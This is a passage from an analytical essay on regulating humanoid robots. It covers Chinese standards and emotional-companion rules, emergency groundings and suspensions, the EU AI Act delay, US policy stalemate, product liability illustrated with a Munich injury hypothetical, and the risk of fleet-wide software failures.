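China has some binding rules that affect humanoids, though none is specific to them. A trial regulation that appeared in April 2026 requires companies and universities that develop AI to set up an ethics review committee or hire one, according to *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Other rules cover AI services that simulate human personality and emotion. China's internet regulator took comments on a draft from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026 (Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026)) and had adopted the rules by the summer. Providers must not encourage emotional dependence and must suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, according to Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup*. Yicai Global's *DroidUp CEO Warns of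 Ethical Risks Around Emotional Companion Robots* discusses these rules in relation to makers of lifelike robots, so a talking companion robot probably has to comply already.

| Chinese measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics review (CSET) | April 2026 | Issued in trial form, binding |
| Rules on human-like AI services (Dao Insights) | By summer 2026 | Adopted, binding on providers |
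| Standard system (CGTN) | February 2026 | Framework for later standards |
| Plan for at least 100 standards (Xinhua) | August 2026 | Proposal, comment period closed |
| First six humanoid standards (Gasgoo) | October 2026 | Approved, voluntary, apply from April 2027 |
| Research ethics guidelines (People's Daily Online) | November 2026 | Issued as guidance |
| Nine mandatory standards (周 and 张) | December 2026 | Proposal to begin drafting |

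The six voluntary standards are the best evidence of speed. In April 2025, officials approved a project to develop what appear, from their titles, to be the same standards (Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025)), and Gasgoo reported their approval in October 2026. That is about 18 months, half the time planned for ISO 25785-1. It also matches the limit for recommended standards that China's market regulator has enforced since January 2025. The limit for mandatory standards is 24 months, and extensions are capped at six and twelve months, as SESEC reports. Here the top of the hierarchy seems to have made the process faster.

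China compares less well on safety rules. AiSeek's *China's humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), an automated news summary, reports an 18-month cycle for each of the nine mandatory standards. If officials approve the projects early in 2027, the finished texts are due around mid-2028, which is also when the drafters of ISO 25785-1 hope to publish. China's standards would be binding, unlike the voluntary international one, but they would not arrive sooner. The six standards that China finished quickly are mostly about what a robot should be able to perceive, plan and do.

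### What a week of comment leaves out

The December comment period contains five working days. At that stage, it is still open whether a mandatory standard is needed and what it should cover. Both questions become harder to reopen once a committee has written a text. SESEC argues that broad consultation at the start of a project matters because mandatory standards affect whole industries. It adds that foreign-owned companies have a legal right to take part in drafting but in many cases have been excluded.

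People will probably get another chance to comment. For an earlier batch of 11 mandatory standards, the market regulator ran its own consultation on the plans, apparently for about a month (SESEC). A 2019 draft of the measures on mandatory standards also lengthened the comment period on the standards themselves from 30 to 60 days, according to SESEC. So the short comment period in December limits scrutiny of the scope more than scrutiny of the detail.

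UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, three of the companies that will have to obey the standards, are helping to draft them. They know more than anyone else about how humanoids fail, but they also benefit from requirements that their own robots already meet and a newcomer's do not. This conflict is not limited to China or to fast procedures. It also exists at ISO, where Agility Robotics is helping to write the standard for its own kind of machine. A short comment period makes the problem worse, because people outside the drafting group have little time to learn about the draft and respond. For example, the ministry wants to curb "excessive emotional companionship". Families who care for an elderly relative can contribute more than a motor engineer on what counts as excessive, but they are unlikely to hear about a consultation that closes within a week.

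It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, since the texts do not exist yet. The ministry could make this easier to judge by publishing the comments it received and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

China's record therefore counts against the claim that hierarchies must be slow to issue rules. It does not yet show that they can control humanoids, which was Ashby and Bar-Yam's concern, because the first humanoid standards apply only from April 2027. The technology is also not simply running ahead of the state, because the ministry drafting the safety rules helps to run the programme that puts the robots to work. If robots arrive in Chinese workplaces before the mandatory standards do, that will be partly because one ministry pushed deployment harder than safety.

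### Stopping things quickly

Governments can also act within days. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. China's aviation regulator grounded the model the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration at first declared the aircraft airworthy, then grounded it on 13 March. Federal aviation law lets the agency issue such an order immediately, without a hearing, if it finds that an emergency exists.

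The American grounding order came quickly if counted from the second crash, three days earlier, but 135 days had passed since the first. In that crash, on 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX went down off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA responded with instructions to pilots. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix the model could have as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the aircraft kept flying.

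California's suspension of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, took a little longer. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits to run cars without a driver, which state rules allow when the department finds an unreasonable risk to the public. The department also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. By the department's account, the company did not at first show officials the part of the video with the dragging, and they received the full recording only on 13 October, 11 days before the suspension.

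The third case concerns software. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. Under export law, the department can require a licence before a company supplies a sensitive product to foreigners, without the public notice that most federal rules need. An executive order issued the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models, but an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

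| Action | Legal power | Days from event to order | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA grounds the 737 MAX, 2019 | Emergency order | 3 from the second crash, 135 from the first | Grounded for 20 months |
| California suspends Cruise, 2023 | Suspension of permits | 22 | General Motors ended the taxi business in December 2024 |
| Commerce Department stops two Anthropic models, 2026 | Export controls | No accident to count from | Models restored after 19 days |

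In all three cases, the company needed the government's permission to carry on, or the government could quickly impose that requirement. A single agency could withdraw permission on its own. Two of the three orders followed a highly visible accident. The orders were also crude, because stopping an aircraft requires much less knowledge than deciding when it is safe. The FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX and 20 months to approve the repair.

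These examples are selected, and the 135 days after the first crash show that an agency with all the necessary powers can still hesitate. But the examples do show that a chain of command can stop things quickly. A hierarchy may even be well suited to this, since a single order reached every 737 MAX in American airspace on the same day.

Humanoids mostly lack the first two conditions. No country appears to require an operating licence for a humanoid in a warehouse or a home. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can arrange a recall quickly if the maker agrees, but otherwise it has to hold a hearing or go to court. European market surveillance officials can act more freely against dangerous products, provided that they hear about the danger. They may not hear about a robot that lurches at a child and misses, because it leaves no physical damage. Legislators could create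 both a power to suspend and a duty to report, but they have not done so. This looks more like a choice, or at least an omission, than a limit on what hierarchies can do.

### A postponement in Brussels

The European Union deliberately delayed some of its own rules on AI. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These duties were due to apply in August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts and toys. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the first date by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2028.

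The European Commission gave practical reasons when it proposed the change in November 2025. The harmonised standards were late, and several countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the law. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what the law required, and at a higher cost. The Commission had also faced political pressure in July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause that week, but the Commission proposed one four months later.

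More than 120 civil society groups objected to the wider package of changes to digital law, which they called the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The EU's data protection authorities accepted that the missing standards were a real difficulty, but they worried about the effect on people's rights and suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Postponement also creates a problem that resembles that of robots sold before a safety rule applies. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so each month of postponement adds systems that may never have to comply.

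The missing standards were a real constraint that legislators had not chosen, but they did choose how to respond. The Machinery Regulation has the same problem with walking robots, and the EU has kept the regulation's starting date, as Le Fil Robotique points out. When standards are late, a legislature can hold companies to a general duty or let them wait, and the EU has done both within the same year.

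The postponement also shows how fast the EU can legislate. The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to adoption, while the law delaying it took less than nine months and involved the same Commission, Parliament and member states. Changing two dates is easier than writing a statute, but a deadline and a shared wish to meet it also made a large difference. This suggests that the structure of the institutions does not set their pace.

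The practical effect on humanoids is fairly small. For instance, an employer that used a robot's cameras and software to assess staff performance would be running a high-risk system and would now have until December 2027 to comply.

### Stalemate in the United States

American politicians disagree about who should regulate AI, and as a result hardly anyone regulates humanoids specifically. Several states have passed their own AI laws. Ingold mentions Colorado, California and Texas, each with different definitions and requirements. Supporters of a national approach say these differences burden companies, especially small ones, while supporters of state laws reply that Congress has put nothing in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Executive Order 14365 set up a task force in the Justice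 Department to challenge such laws in court. States can delay too. Colorado's legislature postponed its AI Act from February to June 2026, before any of it had applied.

Robotics bills in Congress have mostly concerned industrial competition. One would create a national commission on robotics, and another would stop federal agencies from buying humanoids from Chinese companies. Neither seems to have become law, and neither would set safety requirements for robots in homes or warehouses. In March 2026, Ingold thought new federal rules were unlikely in the near term because the administration favours deregulation.

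Robot makers don't want binding rules either. Peggy Johnson, the chief executive of Agility Robotics, has asked American policymakers to rely on voluntary standards led by industry, building on work at ISO, ASTM and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Le Fil Robotique remarks that the company would benefit from influencing the standards before regulation fixes them. Agility's position has some merit, because a committee can revise a voluntary standard without going through a legislature. The United States has also traditionally taken this approach, as with the voluntary standard of 1986.

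The political scientist George Tsebelis offers an explanation for this pattern in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. A federal statute on humanoids would need the House of Representatives, the Senate and normally the president, while an FAA emergency order needs one official. ISO 25785-1 needs the agreement of a committee and then of a large majority of national standards bodies.

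If Tsebelis is right, rulemaking is slower when more parties can refuse, and a strict hierarchy has few such parties. The third premise would then be wrong to attribute slow rulemaking to hierarchy. His account fits the cases here better than the idea that command from the top is slow, since single agencies made the quickest decisions and bodies of equals who had to agree made the slowest. But it doesn't explain every delay, because a report that takes nine months to get from a warehouse to a ministry is delayed by the length of the chain, whether or not anyone along it has a veto.

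An OSHA official cannot waive the hearings that Congress requires, so the agency cannot choose to avoid the delay from those hearings. Congress could change the procedure, but a company that profits from delay needs to persuade only one veto player to block the change. Such delay might last for decades without being inherent in hierarchies.

### The case for slow law

Legislators and constitution-writers created many of these vetoes on purpose, partly to gain time to learn more. The AI Act the Commission proposed in April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating, and the final law has a chapter on such models. If the EU had adopted the original text within a year, it would have had to reopen the law almost immediately.

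Nevada, by contrast, acted early, and in 2011 became the first American state to pass a law on self-driving cars. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, recounts in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) that the law defined autonomous vehicles so broadly that it covered driver-assistance features already on sale, and the legislature had to replace the definition. The mistake did little damage because few cars were involved and the state corrected it quickly. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, had warned in 1996, when writing about the internet, that error in legislation is common, and "never more so than when the technology is galloping forward". He advised legislators to get the general law right and let people work out the rest by contract. This advice only partly applies to robots, because a passer-by knocked down by a humanoid has no contract with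 its maker.

Slower procedures also let more people take part, whereas the week of comment in China left little time for this. Slower procedures make the law more predictable too. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all, including changing the rules so often that people cannot plan by them. If safety requirements changed every year, a company such as Figure AI would have to redesign each robot while still developing it.

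These benefits depend on what people do with the time. The eventual rule improves if regulators spend a year testing balancing controllers or collecting accident reports, but not if it just waits in a queue. Nothing suggests that anyone used the long wait for ISO's revised service-robot standard to learn more about robots. The defence of slow law is convincing for consultation and testing, but it justifies less of the recorded delay than it first appears to.

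### Is the pacing problem overstated?

Some legal scholars doubt that law lags behind technology in any general way. Bennett Moses argued in 2013 that "technology" is a poor target for regulation, because the harms that justify a rule are seldom specific to one technology. A crushed foot is much the same injury whether a humanoid or a forklift caused it, and the employer has the same duty to prevent it. On this view, comparing the dates of robot models with those of robot standards exaggerates the problem, because most new models need no new law.

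Meg Leta Jones, who studies technology policy at Georgetown University, makes a different objection in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018). She argues that societies interpret the same technology in different ways and make different laws for it. She regards the usual account, in which technology advances by itself and law reacts to it, as a form of technological determinism. The contrast between China's plans for emotional robots and the American stalemate would fit her argument well, as would the Chinese deployment programme, in which the state sets the pace of both the technology and the law.

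The story can also serve political purposes. Those who want stronger regulation cite the pacing problem as a reason to make regulators act faster. Thierer, who is sceptical of regulation, argues nearly the opposite, that governments should rely less on formal rules and more on voluntary standards and guidance. The fact that law changes more slowly than technology does not by itself favour either remedy.

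Defenders of the pacing problem can accept much of this and still reply that general duties work well where judges and inspectors know roughly what safe conduct looks like, as they do with forklifts. Nobody has yet supplied a failure rate or a test for a balancing controller, so the old duty covers the robot only formally. Speed also matters more where a mistake is hard to undo. If a court decides five years late who pays for a crushed foot, the victim can still receive the money, but nobody can easily undo five years of a household robot recording a family.

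The critics are more convincing about the comparison of dates than about the substance. The number of months between robot models and standards is little evidence of whether people are less safe, and existing law may be adequate for most hazards. But specific rules are missing for balancing, software that changes after sale, and robots in homes, and people have known about these gaps for some time.

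## Can courts and liability law fill the gap?

Anyone injured by a humanoid robot can sue without waiting for a safety standard or a new agency. Liability law, which determines who must pay for harm, mainly applies general tests of careful conduct and product safety, so it covers a new machine from its first day on sale. This is the best reply to the claim that nobody governs humanoids. Courts have also acted before standards committees in the past. In August 1983, almost three years before the first American robot safety standard, a jury awarded $10 million to the family of Robert Williams, who was killed by a machine at Ford's Michigan plant.

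Robots are not legal persons under current law, as Barfield, Weng and Pagallo explain in *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, so every claim must be brought against a person or a company. There are two main ways to do this.

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Under strict product liability, the injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but it doesn't matter how careful the maker was.

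A product can injure someone without being defective. In Europe, it is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts in many American states ask instead whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, and proving that usually means paying expert witnesses.

### A chair, an update and four defendants

Suppose a family in Munich buys a home humanoid in spring 2027. A Chinese company made the robot, an American company developed its AI model, and a German service firm monitors the robot remotely for a monthly fee. In the autumn, the robot maker sends an update that shortens how long the robot waits before moving furniture near people. At a dinner party, the owner waves towards the table and tells the robot to clear it all away. The robot pulls back a chair as a guest is sitting down, and the guest breaks a wrist.

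| Defendant | Type of claim | What the guest must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Strict product liability | The robot was less safe than people may expect, and this caused the injury | Nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Model developer | Strict liability for a component | The model was defective and made the robot defective | The fault lay in the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions |
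| Service firm | Negligence | A careful firm would have stepped in and prevented the injury | It had no warning and no time |
| Owner | Negligence | A careful owner would have given a clearer command or kept the robot away | The maker advertised a robot that understands ordinary speech |

The claim against the robot maker is the most promising. It rests on German legislation that implements *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the European Union's Product Liability Directive. The directive replaces a 1985 law under which a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. A maker can no longer use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A maker keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so the Chinese company could not defend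 itself by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

The vague command probably would not help the company either. Courts have to consider how people can be expected to use a product, and a company that markets a robot as able to follow ordinary speech should expect vague instructions.

The guest has no access to the robot's logs or to the tests of the update. But once the guest presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such an injury, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the guest only has to show that the robot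 was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The guest does not have to sue in China, because the importer is also liable, as is any representative the maker has authorised in the EU. If there is neither, the firm that stores and ships the robot is liable. This may be one of the more useful provisions for humanoids, since most come from China.

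The guest could also sue the model developer. The directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news notice. If both companies are liable, the guest can recover the full amount from either one and let them split the cost. The service firm and the owner are harder to sue because the guest must prove they were careless. However, a court might treat the firm's monitoring as a component if the robot could not work without it.

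The robot maker's best remaining defence is that, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect while the maker controlled the robot. The unpredictability of learned models matters most here. The guest would probably win this argument, because the maker could easily have tested the update with people sitting down, but a failure that was harder to foresee could leave the victim without compensation. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), reports that Germany is keeping this defence and Finland is continuing to exclude it, so the same accident could have different outcomes in the two countries.

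### Which robots, and in which countries

The directive covers only products first put on the market after 8 December 2026. Robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, even if their makers keep replacing the AI models for years. An injured person might argue that a new model is itself a new product, since the directive counts software as a product, but courts have not yet considered this.

Each member state must also pass its own legislation by 9 December. By Reed Smith's count in about August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026), and Sweden's government proposed one that month (Regeringskansliet, *Stärkt skydd för den som drabbas av skador från bristfälliga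 produkter*, 2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). At least four of the 27 states are therefore ready, and probably more, because Slovakia and the Netherlands were well advanced in August.

Delay matters because a directive binds governments rather than companies. Suppose Austria has missed the deadline and still not written the directive into national law when a robot hurts someone in Vienna. The victim generally cannot rely on the directive against the robot's maker, although Austrian judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

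Liability law also changes slowly. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022, more than four years before it applies, which is longer than the three years planned for ISO 25785-1. But the 1985 rules applied throughout, so injured people could already make a claim, though it was harder than under the new directive.

On the same day in 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what an AI system did. In the Munich case, the guest might then not have had to prove exactly how the service firm's carelessness led to the injury.

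In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states. Industry groups had argued that the new product rules and the AI Act made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. The Commission was also promising to cut regulation, and critics saw the decision as a concession to technology companies. Claims against careless operators and owners still fall under 27 different national legal systems.

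### When nobody seems to be to blame

Even if the guest receives compensation, it may be unclear whether anyone deserves blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. But a machine that keeps learning during use follows rules that its programmers did not write and its operator cannot inspect. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, where no one can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

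One objection is that a company usually knows its robot will sometimes do unexpected things, and by releasing it anyway, chooses to expose other people to that risk. The law has long treated tiger owners this way, although nobody can predict what a tiger will do on a given day. Matthias's argument also depends on the robot learning during use. If a humanoid's model changes only when the maker sends an update, as in Munich, somebody at the company decided to release that update, and a court can examine what that person knew.

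Daniel Tigard objects more broadly in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms, and that people can demand that a company explain itself and change its practices even when no individual deserves punishment. This seems right, but it does not fully answer those who want someone punished. John Danaher called this problem a "retribution gap" in 2016, and strict liability does not close it because it produces only a payment. According to Vice's *Artificial intelligence and the law*, Ryan Calo, the law professor who proposed a federal robotics commission, expects courts to face cases with a victim but no perpetrator.

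Foreseeability creates a narrower gap in the law itself. In Nextgov's *A Brief History of Robot Law* (2016), Calo recalls an American case in which a mill company's blasting frightened a farmer's minks so badly that they ate their young. The court refused to award damages because the blasting could not foreseeably have led to this. American law generally holds blasters strictly liable, so even strict liability has limits when the harm is unusual enough. However, courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. A robot that knocks somebody over causes an ordinary kind of harm, even if the cause of its action is strange.

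### How judges have pictured robots

Judges in these cases may misunderstand the machines. *Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016) presents nine case studies drawn from half a century of American cases involving robots. Judges had to decide, for example, whether a toy robot represented something animate for import duties, and whether robots could "perform" under a tax on performance halls. They also used "robot" as an insult for people who act without judgement, such as a witness who seems to recite a script.

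Calo concludes that judges on the whole have poor and increasingly outdated views of robots. Their most common mistake is to assume that a robot can act only as exactly directed, according to *Ryan Calo on ‘Robots In American Law’*, a talk announcement from the University of Miami School of Law. A judge who believed this might blame the owner in Munich for a bad command without considering other causes.

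The same cases also show courts adapting without new legislation. When a salvage team used a robotic submarine to explore a shipwreck, the court had to decide whether the team possessed a wreck that no diver had touched. According to a summary by the Strauss Center, courts developed a four-part test for such "telepossession" and still use it. The test worked, though one part refers to people on the surface directing the machine, the assumption that Calo criticises.

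Calo's evidence tells us more about judges' general outlook than about how they would handle an injury. Many of the cases concern taxes, property or figures of speech, and older robots did follow fixed programs. More recent cases suggest that courts can cope with shared control. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned two thirds of the fault for a fatal crash to a Tesla driver who had been using the car's driver-assistance system, and one third to Tesla, which said it would appeal. A jury could divide the blame for the Munich accident similarly.

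### Waiting for a ruling

No court appears to have decided an injury claim over a modern AI-driven humanoid. The best-known lawsuit about such a robot is an employment dispute. Figure AI's former head of product safety sued in November 2025, claiming that the company had fired him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure AI denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

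A delivery robot is a closer comparison. In autumn 2023 one of Starship Technologies' wheeled robots crossed in front of a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. As she walked behind it, the robot reversed and knocked her over, then reversed again and hit her while she was on the ground, according to Carey (2026), in *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot*. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture.

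Her lawsuit makes both types of claim, alleging that the robot was defective, that Starship was negligent, and that an unnamed employee who was supposed to monitor the robot failed to control it. Starship blames the plaintiff's own negligence, her earlier injuries and a third party. The company gave the robot's video to the police, so the evidence is better than in many accidents.

Almost three years after the injury, the case was still undecided. The courts may not be responsible for all of that time, because Arizona generally allows two years to file an injury claim and claimants often wait until they know how serious the injury is.

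| Accident | Machine | Outcome | Time from accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, January 1979 | Storage transfer vehicle | Jury award, August 1983 | 55 months |
| Florida, April 2019 | Tesla with driver assistance | Jury verdict, August 2025 | 75 months |
| Arizona, autumn 2023 | Starship delivery robot | Undecided, July 2026 (Carey) | About 33 months so far |
| San Francisco, October 2023 | Cruise driverless taxi | Settlement reported, May 2024 | 7 months |

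These times are shorter than the 93 months OSHA took on average to issue a standard, but a verdict settles one dispute rather than setting a rule for everyone. The Cruise case ended the soonest and gave others the least guidance. Cruise reportedly paid the injured pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million in a private settlement, so no judge ruled on how a driverless car should behave after a collision.

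Guidance on the new European rules will also take years. The law firm Wolf Theiss points out in *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) that courts cannot apply the rules until products are sold under them. Someone then has to be injured and bring a case, and victims have three years to do so after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. When appeal courts rule, the directive requires governments to publish the final judgments and the Commission to collect them in a public database, where a robot maker could learn from another company's case.

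### Paying for harm and preventing it

Liability can improve safety before any court rules, because companies expect to pay for the harm they cause. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as an inequality. A defendant is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* is the resulting loss. A company under strict liability has a financial reason to make the same comparison.

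Suppose a flaw in 10,000 robots injures five people a year, and each injury costs €60,000. A company that had to pay for all five injuries would owe €300,000 a year, so it would save money by spending €100,000 on a fix. But if only one victim in five claims, the company pays €60,000 a year. It then saves money in the first year by leaving the flaw alone, and may never fix it if it plans to replace the model soon. Making defects easier to prove can lead more victims to claim, so it matters for safety as well as for compensation. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the new directive to increase the number of claims.

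The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. For humanoids this is usually the maker, which can test the software and correct every robot, while an owner can do little more than switch one off.

A recent proposal for Chinese law applies Calabresi's reasoning to humanoids. Chinese accident law relies heavily on fault, which is hard to establish when a person and an algorithm share control and the maker holds the data. The proposal would hold the maker responsible first, but allow it to point to the fault of others. It would also require a "black box" that records both the user's commands and the robot's own decisions. It rejects strict liability on the grounds that it could discourage development, and would treat a robot as having malfunctioned only if a reasonable person in its place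 would have avoided the accident.

This comparison works well for the Munich chair, because a careful waiter would have looked first. It works less well for a robot that collapses when its battery fails, since nothing similar happens to people. The proposal would also let makers defend themselves by showing they had met official safety standards. For walking robots, liability would then depend partly on standards that committees have not finished.

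Liability is much weaker at preventing a danger that somebody has already noticed, because a near miss causes no damage to claim for. Courts can order people to stop doing something, but Lemley and Casey (2019) warn that ordering a robot to avoid certain behaviour will often be difficult. A judge could forbid the Munich robot from moving chairs near people, but engineers would still have to turn "near" into a distance and test whether the robot keeps that distance.

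Liability law also tends to miss harm that is spread thinly over many people. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a lost job or the mere recording of family life. Privacy law may help with the recording, as in Illinois, where fixed damages make it worthwhile to sue over a harm that is hard to price.

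Finally, a judgment is worth little if the company that owes the money has gone out of business, which is a real risk in a young industry with many small firms. Aldebaran, the French maker of the Nao and Pepper robots, went bankrupt in June 2025. The directive makes importers liable as well, and it allows but does not require governments to set up compensation funds for victims who cannot collect damages from anyone. Compulsory insurance would be more reliable. Arizona already requires it for delivery robots, although KYMA quotes a lawyer who puts the minimum at $100,000 per robot and Carey puts it at $10,000. Even the larger sum might not cover a spinal fracture, and no country seems to require insurance specifically for a humanoid in a private home.

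## Could one fault spread through a whole fleet before anyone can act?

A lawsuit deals with one injury at a time, but the argument's fourth premise includes systemic failure, in which the same fault appears in thousands of robots at once. There is no public record of a fleet-wide disaster with humanoids, but accident theory and failures in other connected machines give reasons to take the danger seriously.

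### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The book grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a control-panel light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. They could probably have coped with any one of these problems alone.

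Perrow argued that interactive complexity and tight coupling together make such accidents inevitable in the long run, though still rare. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to fix problems. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for engineers to understand how it might fail.

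Humanoids working in a warehouse are loosely coupled. If one misbehaves, a supervisor can switch it off and have a person carry the boxes while the other robots keep working. Most humanoids are also still in labs, at exhibitions or behind barriers, usually with somebody watching. But shared software couples them tightly. A maker can send a new AI model to its whole fleet overnight, some robots may depend on a cloud service, and rival makers may buy the same model or chips. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, points out that weaknesses in shared vision models pass to every system built on them.

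Humanoid fleets have some interactive complexity too, as in the earlier example of the faster robots and the tighter delivery schedule. Perlo and colleagues imagine a group of robots that get stuck in a jam and run people over while trying to free themselves. But one humanoid can hurt only the people near it, and Perrow worried most about systems in which a single accident could kill hundreds or thousands. For humanoids to cause a disaster on that scale, many would have to fail dangerously at the same time.

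Perrow also thought that tightly coupled systems need central command and drilled responses, while complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both, and he doubted that one organisation could provide them. If he was right, replacing a hierarchy with a looser network would not solve the problem.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations do manage both. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company with a nuclear plant, and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, rank governs routine work, but when aircraft are landing in quick succession, decisions pass to whoever knows most, and even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations. Crews train constantly, check each other's work and report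 their own mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's.

The Berkeley findings apply only partly to humanoids. A warehouse worker can stop one robot but can't halt an update, because only the maker controls the software. Aircraft carrier crews also had decades of experience, while Figure AI retired one of its models after 11 months at BMW. A company that makes, runs and monitors its own fleet is more likely to meet the conditions for high reliability than one that sells robots to thousands of buyers.

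### A hundred accidents or one

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables or misdirects many machines at once. Suppose 100,000 humanoids run the same software. In one case, each robot independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous fault each year. In another, the maker sends a monthly update, and 1 in 1,000 updates has a dangerous fault that affects every robot.

| | Independent faults | Faulty updates |
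|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | About 100 separate incidents | No incidents |
| Chance that all 100,000 fail together in a year | Practically zero | 1.2% |
| Robots affected per year, on average | 100 | 1,200 |

If each update has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad update among twelve in a year is 1 − 0.999^12, or 1.2%. Over ten years, the risk rises to about 11%. A maker would still have an 89% chance of a perfect record for that decade, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published a failure rate for humanoid updates and no maker yet has 100,000 humanoids in use.

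Even a very thorough inspection of single products misses the second kind of risk. Suppose only 1 update in 12,000 is faulty. Each robot then has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of failing, as in the first case, so an inspector who tested one robot would find no difference. But the first fleet has about a hundred scattered incidents a year, while the second has a small chance of 100,000 at once. Whether the faults occur together depends on how the maker tests and releases its software.

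Splitting the market among more makers makes common-cause failures smaller but more frequent. If 20 makers each had 5,000 robots and wrote their own updates, the chance of at least one bad update in a year would be 21%, but each bad update would reach only 5,000 robots. The average number of robots affected per year would stay at 1,200. If all 20 makers bought their AI model from the same supplier, a fault in that model could still reach every robot.

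A maker can also release an update in stages, starting with 1% of the fleet. This works well for faults that appear immediately, but less well for rare ones. If an update makes each robot fail once in 10,000 days, a one-day trial on 1,000 robots has only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. Once released to the whole fleet of 100,000, the update would cause about ten failures a day.

### Shared failures in other machines

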